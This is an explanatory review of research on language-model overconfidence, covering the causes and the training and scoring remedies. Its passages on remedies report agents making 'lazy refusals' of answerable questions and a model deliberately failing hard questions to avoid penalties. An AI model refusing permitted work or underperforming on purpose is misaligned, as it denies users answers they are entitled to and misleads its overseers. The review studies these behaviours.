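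Reasoning models are a harder case, because what they write can contain new information. When a model writes out a multiplication, the intermediate results are information it did not have at the start, and it is right to rely on them. nostalgebraist makes an exception for this kind of working. A reader replying to the post cited a published chain of reasoning in which OpenAI's o1 began to state a fact, stopped because it had not yet worked the fact out, and went back to do so. Training can therefore weaken the pull towards consistency, wherever it came from.

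### People write when they are sure

The simplest argument is that models are overconfident because people are. It combines two separate claims, that people who write are too sure of themselves and that unsure people don't write.

The second could cause overconfidence even if every writer were perfectly calibrated. Suppose 100 people see a question on a forum. Ten know the answer and post it, and the other 90 move on. The page now contains ten confident, correct answers and no "I don't know". A model trained on such pages learns that questions get confident answers. The tone is easier to learn than the facts, because it is the same on every page while the facts differ each time. If the model recovers the right answer only 40% of the time but adopts the confident tone every time, it will be badly overconfident.

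This supplies the premise that the theorems lacked. A model has to guess at facts it has not seen, and it learned to phrase its guesses mostly from people who knew the facts they were stating. It also learned from hedges such as "probably" and "I think", but these mark the writer's uncertainty rather than the model's. A model that copied them faithfully would hedge about dark matter, as experts do, but state an obscure person's birthday flatly even when it was guessing.

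Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, tested whether models inherit the bias. They had a program combine facts from Wikidata, a public database, by logical rules into 10,000 new yes-or-no questions, so that the models couldn't have memorised the answers. Five models answered the questions and gave a probability that each answer was correct. People recruited online did the same for ten questions each, from a subset of 2,000.

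| | Right answers | Average confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 35% | 94% | 59 points |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 94% | 30 points |
| o1 | 73% | 95% | 22 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 86% | 23 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 61% | 94% | 33 points |
| People | 66% | 70% | 4 points |

The last column is calculated from unrounded figures. People were about as accurate as GPT-4o and far less overconfident. GPT-3.5 scored below the 50% expected from random guessing, so it must have systematically favoured the wrong answer. Its 59 points of overconfidence here are therefore a poor guide to how overconfident it was in general.

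When people were completely sure, though, they were right only 81% of the time, compared with 80% for GPT-4o, 83% for Llama 3.1 and 86% for o1. People and models differed more when their confidence was lower. For every ten-point drop in people's confidence, their accuracy fell by about five points, and when they reported 50% confidence they were right 54% of the time. For GPT-4o and o1, accuracy fell by more than 25 points for every ten-point drop in confidence. The models' confidence was lower on harder questions, but not nearly low enough to match their accuracy.

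Sun and colleagues compare models' overconfidence to the Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of people who know little about a subject to overrate themselves. They argue that a person may recognise a question as being about Roman history and remember knowing little of it, while a model has no mechanism for detecting what was missing from its training. This claim is too strong, because Ahdritz and colleagues found traces of such information in models' internal activity. Part of the problem may be that this information doesn't reach the confidence figure a model states.

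These results count against the idea that models directly copied people's self-assessment. If a model had absorbed how sure people are, it should have been overconfident by about four points and unsure about much the same questions as people. But across questions, the correlation between the models' average confidence and people's was only 0.08.

The results fit much better with the argument that people tend to write when they are sure. In the experiment, people gave a confidence of exactly 50% for almost 35% of their answers. They answered because the researchers asked them to, and few would have posted such a guess on the internet. The answers they were certain of are closer to what people write, and on those they were as overconfident as the better models. A model that learned its confidence from the sure answers and applied it to every question would look a lot like GPT-4o. This is only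 an interpretation, since Sun and colleagues did not examine how confident the training text was.

In a second experiment, people could revise their answers after seeing a model's. Their accuracy rose by 5.6 to 7 percentage points, but their confidence rose more, so their overconfidence grew by 4.2 points when they saw only the model's answer and by 7.6 when they also saw its confidence. If people then write down their conclusions, some of the extra confidence will end up in the text used to train later models.

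The experiment can't separate the effect of the training text from that of later training, because all five models were finished assistants. Four of them stated 94% or 95% confidence, while their accuracy ranged from 35% to 73%. This looks more like a habit of giving numbers like these than an estimate based on each model's knowledge. The habit could have come from pretraining, since people write "I'm 95% sure" more often than "I'm 63% sure". It could also have come from later training, since human raters may prefer an assistant that sounds certain. To tell these apart, researchers would have to put the same questions to a base model and to the assistant made from it.

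## The case that overconfidence is added after pretraining

In an early comparison of this kind, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic gave base models multiple-choice questions with lettered options and recorded the probability the models assigned to each letter. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was well calibrated, and the smaller ones were less so. Replacing one of the options with "none of the above" lowered both accuracy and calibration.

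Assistants trained from these models with human feedback looked badly miscalibrated, but raising the temperature repaired most of the damage. A temperature of $T$ turns each probability $p_i$ into

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

With two options at 95% and 5%, a temperature of 2.5 gives 76% and 24%. Kadavath and colleagues found that the same temperature worked on several tests. Training on human feedback therefore seems to have pushed the probabilities towards 0% and 100% while leaving them mostly in the right order.

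OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 compares the model's confidence with its accuracy on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects. Before post-training, the two differed by less than one percentage point on average (an expected calibration error of 0.007). After post-training, they differed by about seven points (0.074). This test measured the probability of a single letter, so it doesn't tell us whether a base model is calibrated when it answers in its own words.

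### Fifty answers to each question

Nakkiran and colleagues tested this by measuring semantic calibration. They asked the model each question 50 times and grouped its answers by meaning, using another language model where simple text matching was not enough. They took the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence.

Their explanation of why base models should do well rests on the easy gain in training loss that is open to any model that is 70% confident but right only 60% of the time. Counting only whether the true text gives the model's favoured answer, such a model's average loss is

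$$-0.6 \ln 0.7 - 0.4 \ln 0.3 = 0.696$$

With 60% confidence the loss would be 0.673, a reduction the model could make without learning any new facts. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated on a set of questions exactly when no rule such as "replace 70% confidence with 60%" would lower its loss on them. They assume that pretraining finds any such loss-lowering rule that is easy to learn, which is plausible, but they have only partial proofs of it.

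The gain may not be easy to learn, because the model has to make the change one token at a time. Suppose it answers a question about the capital of Australia with "Canberra" 40% of the time, "It's Canberra" 30% and "It's Sydney" 30%. To lower Canberra's total from 70% to 60% while keeping its two wordings in the same proportion, the model must begin with "Canberra" 34% of the time. After "It's", it must continue with "Canberra" 39% of the time instead of 50%. The right adjustment to the first token depends on how answers that begin with "It's" usually end, so the model must predict its own spread of answers before it writes anything, though it doesn't have to identify the correct one.

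Nakkiran and colleagues tested this requirement on school mathematics problems. For base models from the Qwen2.5 family, they trained a small add-on to predict a model's final answers from the question alone. The model was well calibrated where the add-on predicted well. When the model reasoned step by step, the add-on predicted badly and the model was poorly calibrated.

The main experiments covered Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They used four datasets: TriviaQA and SimpleQA, which test factual knowledge, GSM8K, which contains school-level mathematics, and OpenMathInstruct-2, which contains mostly competition-level mathematics. Base models that answered in a word or a sentence were nearly always well calibrated, even those with under a billion parameters. Many post-trained models were poorly calibrated, and these were usually overconfident.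 The result for base models is more impressive because it includes SimpleQA, whose creators chose questions that GPT models found hard. Selecting questions this way tends to make models look overconfident.

Step-by-step reasoning made base models underconfident on mathematics. Suppose 30 of 50 attempts reach the right answer and the other 20 reach various wrong ones. The model's confidence in the right answer is then 60%, but on questions like this its most common answer is almost always right. Post-trained models that reasoned step by step were underconfident on the school problems and overconfident on the harder ones.

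These results are consistent with the argument that models learn a confident tone from text, because a base model with well-calibrated probabilities can still state every guess without hedging.

### Reward models that mark down hedging

People can't rate every reply during training, so engineers train a second model, a reward model, to predict their ratings. They then train the assistant to produce replies that this model rates highly, so a bias in the reward model can pass to the assistant. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024), by Jixuan Leng and colleagues, tested reward models on replies that came with a confidence score. All of them favoured replies with high confidence scores, some much more strongly than others. The paper also used five sets of questions to compare models before and after training with human feedback, and the trained models were consistently overconfident in what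 they stated.

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) did a similar test with words. A reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, compared with 0.82 for statements with an emphatic phrase such as "I'm certain" and −1.86 for hedged statements. The penalty for hedging seems to come from human raters, who tended to choose replies without hedges but did not favour emphatic phrases.

In the same study, models trained with human feedback used more emphatic phrases than hedges, while base models and models trained only on example answers did the reverse. This counts against one version of the argument from text, since pretraining evidently did not teach these models to use emphatic phrases more often than hedges. It may still have taught them to make plain statements most of the time.

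Reward models are still biased against hedging. An ideal one would rank a plain right answer first, followed by a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a plain wrong answer. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that every reward model it tested scored plain wrong answers higher than hedged wrong ones. The models' accuracy also fell by an average of 22.6% when the right answer contained a hedge. Training an assistant on such scores can teach it to drop hedges even when they are warranted.

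### Preference collapse

Training on people's preferences can raise a model's confidence even if those people don't mind hedged answers. Jiancong Xiao and colleagues (2025) attribute this to what they call preference collapse, in which a model puts nearly all its probability on the answer people prefer, leaving little for others that may be correct.

The mathematics of the usual training method shows how this can happen. The method rewards high scores but penalises the model for moving away from its starting point. If $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability that the model first gave to reply $y$, $r(y)$ is the reward, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, the best the model can do is

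$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Suppose two replies start out equally likely and 70% of raters prefer A to B. In the standard model of preferences, the difference in reward is then $\ln(70/30)$, or 0.85. If $\beta$ is 1, the trained model gives A 70% of the time, in line with the raters. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the odds in favour of A become about 4,800 to 1. Engineers choose $\beta$ to get good replies, so the model's probabilities need not match the raters' votes.

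A popular alternative, direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses pairs of better and worse replies without a separate reward model. Its loss on each pair is $\ln(1+e^{-m})$, where $m$ measures how far training has shifted the odds towards the better reply. The loss falls from 0.69 at $m = 0$ to 0.13 at $m = 2$ and 0.02 at $m = 4$, but it never reaches zero, so shifting the odds further always lowers it. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that this produces extreme confidence even in answers that the model has no knowledge to support.

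To a user, a collapse would look like a model repeating the same wrong answer. In their experiments, they took wrong answers that post-trained models had given with at least 95% confidence, and asked each question ten more times with some randomness. The model kept repeating the same wrong answer in 68.4% of cases. Agreement among samples helped to distinguish right answers from wrong ones in base models, with an AUROC of 0.78, but in post-trained models the AUROC was 0.51, barely better than chance. Asking a chatbot the same question again to see whether its answer changes would therefore be little use on questions like these. The experiment shows that the probabilities have become concentrated, but not that human preferences caused it.

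### Tests that never reward "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues blame overconfidence on the way developers grade models. Most tests give zero points for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so a guess with probability $p$ of being right scores $p$ points on average. Guessing therefore never lowers the average score, even for a stranger's birthday, where $p$ is 1/365. Of ten popular tests Kalai and colleagues reviewed, nine gave no credit for abstaining, and the other gave only partial credit.

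This explains why a model might answer when its own probabilities show that it is guessing. It doesn't explain why the model would claim to be 95% sure, because such a test doesn't score stated confidence. The bias in reward models could then push that confidence up without affecting the test score.

Training with right-or-wrong rewards also seems to raise the model's internal confidence. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with a reward only for correct answers, and tested it on a competition for strong school students. Average confidence and accuracy both rose during training, but a measure of overconfidence also rose, from 0.312 to 0.362. That increase is fairly small, and the model had already been through post-training before the experiment.

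### Confidence in its own answers

A chatbot receives a conversation as text with markers that show which words are the user's and which are the assistant's. Base models normally run without this chat format, so comparing a base model with an assistant usually changes both the training and the format. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) separated the two by testing six assistants from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on MMLU questions, with and without the format. They measured each model's confidence in all four options for each question. The table gives the ECE averaged over the six models, in percentage points.

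| Measure of confidence | Base model | Assistant, no chat format | Assistant, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the option's letter | 6 | 19 | 22 |
| Probability of "True" when asked if the option is correct | 10 | 27 | 29 |
| Stated percentage | 39 | 55 | 61 |
| Stated level, from "very low" to "very high" | 34 | 45 | 50 |

By every measure, post-training harmed calibration more than the chat format did. But the base models were already poorly calibrated when they had to state their confidence. Only one option in four is correct, so underconfidence could account for at most 25 points of the 39-point error in stated percentages, and at least 14 must come from overconfidence. These models assigned fairly sensible probabilities to the answer letters but had not learned to express them as numbers or words, which suggests that stated overconfidence comes partly from pretraining.

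Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues then tested whether an assistant's confidence in an answer depends on who gives it. They showed each assistant a question and an answer, with the answer in either the assistant's own turn or the user's message, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. Confidence was higher when the answer was in the assistant's turn, by an average of 16 points for the probability of "True", 18 for stated percentages and 27 for stated levels. Confidence in the four options should add up to 100%, since only one can be right. Depending on the measure, the total was between 198% and 315% for answers in the assistant's turn and between 135% and 243% for answers in the user's message.

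On average, the same bias appeared on school mathematics, TruthfulQA and questions without listed options. GPT-5.2 also showed it on MMLU, with gaps of 8 to 22 points. The comparison is imperfect because the request for a percentage referred to "your answer" in one case and "the answer" in the other. Still, simple deference to users would have made the models surer of the user's answers, but they were less sure of them.

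This supports part of nostalgebraist's account, in which a model treats its own words as if a well-informed author had written them. The researchers supplied the answers, including the wrong ones, so the model's confidence rose only because of where they appeared in the conversation. But the account's claims about pretraining don't clearly explain why the user's words should count for less. The difference is easier to explain if post-training has cast the assistant as an expert and the user as someone who needs help. It could also come from pretraining, since people in written conversations tend to stand by their own answers. Researchers could test this by giving a base model two versions of a quiz transcript, one attributing an answer to the contestant and the other attributing the same answer to the host.

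### When calibration gets worse

Some developers publish a model at several points in its training, which lets researchers see when its calibration worsens. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B. The base model and a version trained on example answers were both better calibrated than a version that had also gone through DPO. This fits their theory, because pretraining and training on example answers both use cross-entropy, while DPO does not.

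Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BaseCal*, found that calibration began to worsen earlier. They tested Olmo 2, a fully open model with 7 billion parameters, on TriviaQA. The base model was better calibrated than any of the later versions. ECE was 0.163 after training on example answers, 0.196 after DPO, and 0.212 after a final round of reinforcement learning.

*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found contrary evidence when it trained the assistant Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the same data in three ways. Training on example answers gave an expected calibration error (ECE) of only 0.034, while reinforcement learning and direct preference optimization (DPO) left the model less well calibrated.

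Differences in the training examples may explain much of this disagreement. Cross-entropy calibrates a model to the examples it learns from. In *Know When You're Wrong*, the examples came from the same tasks as the test and included practice at judging answers. Ordinary example answers come from people or models that know the facts, so a model that imitates them learns to sound sure about things it doesn't know. The studies also measured confidence differently. Tan and colleagues averaged the probabilities of the tokens in an answer, but that average also rises when a model's style becomes more predictable. Nakkiran and colleagues avoided this problem by counting how often a model's answers had the same meaning.

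Huang and colleagues compared five pairs of models on 22,267 factual questions, in one of the largest comparisons. They found that errors made with at least 95% confidence became 10 to 35 times as common after post-training. The last two columns of the table give the share of answers at that confidence level that were right, calculated from their counts.

| Model | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained | Confident answers right, base | Confident answers right, post-trained |
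|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.097 | 0.378 | 96% | 75% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.042 | 0.400 | 97% | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.018 | 0.262 | 97% | 89% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.017 | 0.264 | 97% | 89% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.066 | 0.371 | 96% | 77% |

The fall from about 97% to between 74% and 89% is serious but much less dramatic than a 35-fold increase. The post-trained models were confident far more often, both when they were right and when they were wrong. Their accuracy was also 8 to 11 percentage points lower than that of their base models, though the worked examples in the base models' prompts may have helped them.

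Huang and colleagues also ran three assistants with the same bare prompts as their base models. Confident errors became less common but were still 4 to 14 times as frequent as in the base models. Llama 3 8B made 18 confident errors as a base model, 637 as an assistant with the chat format and 108 without it. Dropping the format therefore removed 85% of the increase, and for Mistral-7B it removed about half. These counts don't support the paper's conclusion that most of the increase comes from changes inside the model and that the chat format plays a smaller part. In the multiple-choice test by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, however, the format accounted for only about a sixth of the rise in letter-probability ECE. Perhaps the format matters more when a model writes a free answer, because it then changes the style of the whole reply.

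*SupportCal* (2026) also found that base models were generally better calibrated than their post-trained versions on medical exam questions. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared base and post-trained models layer by layer on MMLU. When both models chose the same answer, their predictions stayed similar through the layers, but the post-trained model ended up more confident. When they chose different answers, their predictions diverged sharply at a middle layer. The cases of agreement are the clearest examples of added confidence, because post-training made the model more confident without changing its answer.

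With reasoning models, the result also depends on when the researcher measures confidence, because reinforcement learning can make a model's confidence misleading before it reasons but leave it useful afterwards. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, started from the assistant Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and trained several versions on the same mathematics problems. Before any reasoning, the confidence of the version trained with reinforcement learning was worse than chance at predicting which problems it would solve, with an AUROC of 0.32 compared with 0.59 for the original assistant. After the reasoning, taking the most common answer among its most confident 10% of attempts raised accuracy from 57.4% to 62.8%. The same procedure lowered the accuracy of a version trained on example solutions from 59.8% to 54.4%.

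### Contested questions and unfamiliar tasks

Most of the evidence that base models are well calibrated comes from trivia, school subjects and mathematics, where what people write is mostly correct. Nakkiran and colleagues acknowledge they would expect a different result on TruthfulQA, where a base model can match what people write and still be wrong.

On questions where many writers are confidently wrong, such as those about diet or economic policy, a base model may be poorly calibrated even before post-training. Post-training could even help by making the model more likely to answer as an expert would. The GPT-4 result on MMLU is therefore weak evidence of how far to trust a base model on these questions.

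Base models can also be badly calibrated on uncontroversial tasks. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested models on sorting messages by the sender's intent, without examples. Post-training made calibration worse in five of eight pairs and better in three. The ECE fell from 0.173 to 0.066 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.396 to 0.329 for Llama 3.1 8B. The same Llama base model had an ECE of only 0.018 on the trivia questions that Huang and colleagues used. The theory of Nakkiran and colleagues applies only to questions that resemble the pretraining text, which probably contains many more quizzes than lists of messages with category labels.

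Even among factual questions, base models' calibration varies with the dataset. Tan and colleagues had base models assign probabilities to answers that assistants had written. These probabilities had an ECE of 3 to 11 percentage points on TriviaQA and 23 to 32 points on Natural Questions, a set of real queries to Google. The assistants' own probabilities on Natural Questions were worse, at 44 to 56 points. The test of the base models is indirect, because a base model may judge another model's answer differently from its own. But if the figures roughly reflect the base models' calibration, post-training nearly doubled an already large error on Natural Questions.

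## Can training remove overconfidence?

If post-training makes models more overconfident, a different kind of post-training might make them less so. Developers could change how they score answers, or reward a model for accurate confidence as well as right answers. They could also change how they interpret a model's confidence without changing the model.

### Points for not guessing

Under ordinary grading, a guess can only help. Kalai and colleagues propose to change this by telling the model, in the question itself, how confident it should be before it answers. The instruction gives a confidence target $t$ between 0 and 1. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. If the model's answer has a probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is

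$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

This is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$, so answering pays only above the target.

With a target of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) An answer with an 80% chance of being right is worth $0.8 - 0.2 \times 3 = 0.2$ points on average, and one with a 70% chance is worth −0.2. A guess at a stranger's birthday loses almost 3 points on average. The penalty for a wrong answer rises to 9 points at a target of 90% and falls to zero at a target of zero, as in ordinary grading.

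Some exams for people have long penalised wrong answers, including India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT. The newer idea is to tell the model the confidence target. If the penalty is hidden, a larger one favours more cautious models, so the ranking depends on the penalty the testers chose. A model that knows the target can adjust how readily it answers, so a single model can rank first at every target. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration. Testers can check it by setting the same questions at several targets and comparing the rates of right and wrong answers. The model never has to state a probability, which avoids replies like "I'm 1/365 certain" about a birthday.

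OpenAI's SimpleQA figures show how much the scoring matters. With a target of 50%, where each mistake loses one point, o4-mini would have scored −51 on every 100 questions and GPT-5-thinking-mini −4. A model that always answered "I don't know" would have scored 0, higher than both. The comparison is unfair because nobody told the models about a penalty, which is a good reason to state the target in the question.

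### Rewarding accurate confidence

Developers can also build confidence into the training reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model give an answer and a confidence $q$, then subtracted a Brier penalty from the usual point for a right answer. A right answer earns $1-(1-q)^2$ and a wrong one loses $q^2$. A mistake made with 90% confidence therefore costs 0.81, and one made with 10% confidence costs 0.01. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

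$$p\left[1-(1-q)^2\right] - (1-p)\,q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The last term disappears only when $q = p$, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. (A penalty with this property is called a proper scoring rule.) The model then receives $p^2$, which is largest when it chooses the answer most likely to be right.

This reward is a close relative of the confidence target. Chee Heng Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, prove a general link between the two. Suppose that a tester draws the target at random, with low targets likelier than high ones (a density of $2(1-t)$), and that the model answers whenever its stated confidence is above the target. The average scores for right and wrong answers are then

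$$\int_0^q 2(1-t)\,dt = 1-(1-q)^2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad -\int_0^q 2(1-t)\,\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt = -q^2$$

Damani and colleagues used exactly these rewards. Training a model on its stated confidence in this way is like testing it at every target at once.

The point for a right answer is essential. With the Brier penalty alone, a model can get a perfect score by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0% confidence. When Chee Heng Tan and colleagues trained a small Qwen model this way, its accuracy fell to almost zero. If the point is kept but the penalty is doubled, the best expected reward for a real attempt is $p(2p-1)$, where $p is the chance of being right. This is negative when $p$ is below a half, so on hard questions the model does better by failing deliberately, which scores zero. Compared with training for right answers alone, this reward cut accuracy on one set of questions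 from 21% to 10% in the hardest group and from 63% to 53% in the easiest. Some replies were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. With the point and a single penalty, accuracy hardly changed.

Damani and colleagues started from the base model Qwen2.5-7B. They trained one version on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. For two-thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of those paragraphs, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. They trained another version on 15,000 mathematics problems. The table compares the new reward with ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards only right answers. The "other subjects" columns show averages over five or six question sets that the training did not cover, such as trivia and graduate-level science.

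| Model | Accuracy, trained subject | ECE, trained subject | Accuracy, other subjects | ECE, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA: ordinary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA: calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Mathematics: base model | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| Mathematics: ordinary reward | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
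| Mathematics: calibration reward | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

On the trained subject, the new reward removed most of the calibration error and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. On other subjects, it roughly halved the error that ordinary training left, but the average gap was still large, at 21 to 25 points. On those subjects, the model's stated confidence in contradictory answers also added up to more than 100%, so at least some of the remaining error is overconfidence.

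Most of the improvement came from changing the reward. Asking the ordinarily trained model to reason about its uncertainty, without changing its reward, lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The specially trained model had an ECE of 0.09 even when told to skip that reasoning. A separate classifier, trained to predict whether the ordinary model's answers were right, was competitive with the specially trained model. Its ECE was 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 on other subjects, and in mathematics it was better at telling right answers from wrong ones (an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67). But the classifier requires running a second large model.

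Developers can also choose which way a model errs. Chee Heng Tan and colleagues designed some rewards that punish slight overconfidence more than slight underconfidence, and others that do the reverse. The trained models mostly leaned in the intended direction. This could be useful for a medical assistant, because needless doubt may do less harm there than false certainty.

More recent work changes where the confidence comes from. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses confidence that the model states during its reasoning as well as with its final answer. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) trains a separate read-out, so the model does not have to write its confidence as a number.

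### Reading a finished model differently

The remedies that take the least computation leave the model unchanged. Temperature scaling softens its probabilities by an amount fitted to questions with known answers. *BaseCal*, by Hexiang Tan and colleagues, compared this with using the base model's probabilities for the assistant's answer. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, the assistant's own expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.17. Temperature scaling reduced it to 0.02, and using the base model's probabilities reduced it to 0.03. On Natural Questions, where the assistant's ECE was 0.45, temperature scaling reduced it to 0.05, but the base model's probabilities reduced it only to 0.25.

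However, temperature scaling needs labelled answers, and it transfers badly. When a temperature fitted on one set of questions was applied to another, the ECE was about nine points higher on average than when it was fitted and tested on the same set. A temperature is a single number fitted to how often the model is right on one kind of question. If the model sounds equally sure about easy trivia and obscure queries, the same temperature can't correct its confidence on both.

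Running a second model for every answer takes a lot of computation, so the researchers also trained a linear conversion from the assistant's internal activity to the base model's. Training it required questions but no answers. With the conversion, ECE averaged 0.186 across five datasets and three assistants, compared with 0.164 for the base model itself, and the conversion worked about as well on new datasets as on familiar ones. These results suggest that much of the information behind the base model's calibration remains in the network after post-training. But the method requires access to the model's internals, which most users of commercial chatbots don't have. It also can't reduce confidence in a popular myth that the base model has also learned.

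Anyone can try the remaining remedy, which is to present the assistant's answer as the user's before asking how likely it is to be correct. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest this because assistants rate their own answers too highly. On MMLU, it reduced the ECE by an average of 10 percentage points for the probability of "True", 18 for stated percentages and 26 for stated levels such as "high". For GPT-5.2, the reductions were 8, 9 and 11 points. The assistants' error on stated percentages averaged about 61 points to begin with, so most of it would remain.

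All of these methods improve the confidence estimate for an answer without changing the answer. Someone who asks about a drug dose will read the same unqualified sentence as before, unless the product shows the estimate or withholds answers whose estimates fall below a threshold.

### Long answers and long tasks

Most of these tests use short questions with one right answer. If a model writes a whole biography, a reader could not tell from a single confidence figure which statement to check. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider it an open problem to define confidence and correctness for free writing. Chee Heng Tan and colleagues describe one method that has the model attach a confidence figure to each sentence and rewards it according to whether a judge finds that sentence factually correct. This makes the figures more useful, but a judge has to check every sentence.

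Long tasks add another difficulty because an agent, meaning a model that uses tools over many steps, builds each step on earlier ones, so its errors can compound. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense therefore argue that testers should measure calibration throughout the reasoning, since checking only the final answer misses earlier mistakes. None of the methods above has been shown to do this. Hexiang Tan and colleagues say they have not tested their method on long answers or complex reasoning.

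Training an agent to decline questions it can't answer can also teach it to give up on some it could have answered. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) calls this "lazy refusal" in its study of agents that search for information. These agents tend towards it because declining takes one short reply while a search takes many steps. The paper's remedy is to give a smaller reward for declining a question that the model could probably answer, judging by how often an earlier version got it right. It also lowers the reward for declining when refusals become too common and raises it when they become too rare.

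### What it costs to say "I don't know"

A model that can't tell its good answers from its bad ones has to withhold many right answers to avoid wrong ones. If the invented model in the earlier 100-question example answered only when it was 90% confident, it would avoid 21 wrong answers but withhold 29 right ones. Even its "90%" answers were right only 70% of the time, so if it corrected its confidence and then had to be 75% confident to answer, it would rationally decline all 100 questions, which would help no one.

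Results from trained models are more encouraging. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for abstaining can significantly reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trained a model with 3 billion parameters to decline questions that lacked necessary information and to explain the problem. The model still did well on answerable questions. Detecting missing information is probably easier than recognising ignorance, though, because the gap is visible in the question. The wording of a question about a stranger's birthday doesn't show whether the model has learned the date.

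A common reward gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a mistake, which sets a confidence threshold of 50%. *TIAR* (2026) objects that this threshold stays the same however hard the questions are. A fixed threshold makes sense for users, since the harm from a wrong answer may not depend on how hard the question was. The objection is stronger during training, because a model that solves 10% of a set of hard problems scores higher by declining them all, and if it stops trying, it will never learn to solve the rest.

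It is also uncertain whether abstention requires this sort of training. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) compares it with alternatives that use fewer resources, such as changing the prompt or choosing afterwards which answers to release. The paper notes that earlier studies used different data, rewards and methods of checking answers, so we can't tell from their gains which approach will work best for a particular model.

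### Who marks the answers?

To reward accurate confidence, someone or something must decide whether the answer was right. Damani and colleagues compared the model's HotpotQA answers word for word with an answer key and checked its mathematics answers with a program. Chee Heng Tan and colleagues warn that marking errors may affect the model's confidence. The mathematics of the reward supports this warning, because when a judge decides the reward, the model does best by stating the probability that the judge will approve its answer, whether or not the answer is true.

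For example, suppose a judge approves 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, because some wrong answers sound convincing. If the model's answer has only a 10% chance of being right, the probability of approval is

$$0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.3 = 0.36$$

So the model gets the most reward by claiming 36% confidence, and training has made it overconfident by 26 points. It also gets more reward by choosing whichever answer the judge is most likely to approve. If the judge is too strict, as when a word-for-word comparison rejects right answers for their phrasing, the model learns to be underconfident.

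Rewarding a model according to human judgement therefore calibrates it to human judgement. This matters more when judges rely on memory, because they will pass popular myths on to the model. Judges who consult records or repeat an experiment bring in information the model may not have had. Answer keys have the same weakness, because people write them. A medical exam from 1980 would have rewarded a model for being sure that stress causes ulcers.

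Some rewards, such as those from proof checkers, software tests and forecast outcomes, depend much less on opinion. Training on them would partly address Silver and Sutton's objection to human judgement. But forecasts take time to resolve, and a model that learns to be well calibrated about elections may not be well calibrated about its own plans.

### Could a very capable system stay overconfident?

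This question matters most for systems that people might trust with large decisions, such as how to build a more powerful AI safely. A system with good intentions could do great damage if it were sure of a plan that would fail. People concerned about advanced AI disagree about whether this danger will last.

Those who expect overconfidence to go away argue that it is a predictable error, which a capable system should be able to correct. If a system finds that the plans it rates at 90% work 60% of the time, it can start rating them at 60% without learning anything new about the plans. It also has a reason to do so, because overconfidence makes its own projects fail. A system that didn't correct itself would be less capable as a result, and might well fail at something small enough to serve as a warning. They also argue that people often say "overconfident" when they mean "wrong". If a system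 misunderstands one subject, lowering all its confidence figures won't help.

The opposing argument is that calibration is only one useful trait among many. Plenty of successful people judge their own chances badly and make up for it with skill or persistence. Developers have limited time and computing power, and may get more from improving a model's programming ability than its calibration. Correcting overconfidence could also damage other abilities, as the doubled Brier penalty did. And the first systems capable of serious harm could be far from ideal reasoners, so they could be poorly calibrated even though an ideal reasoner would not be.

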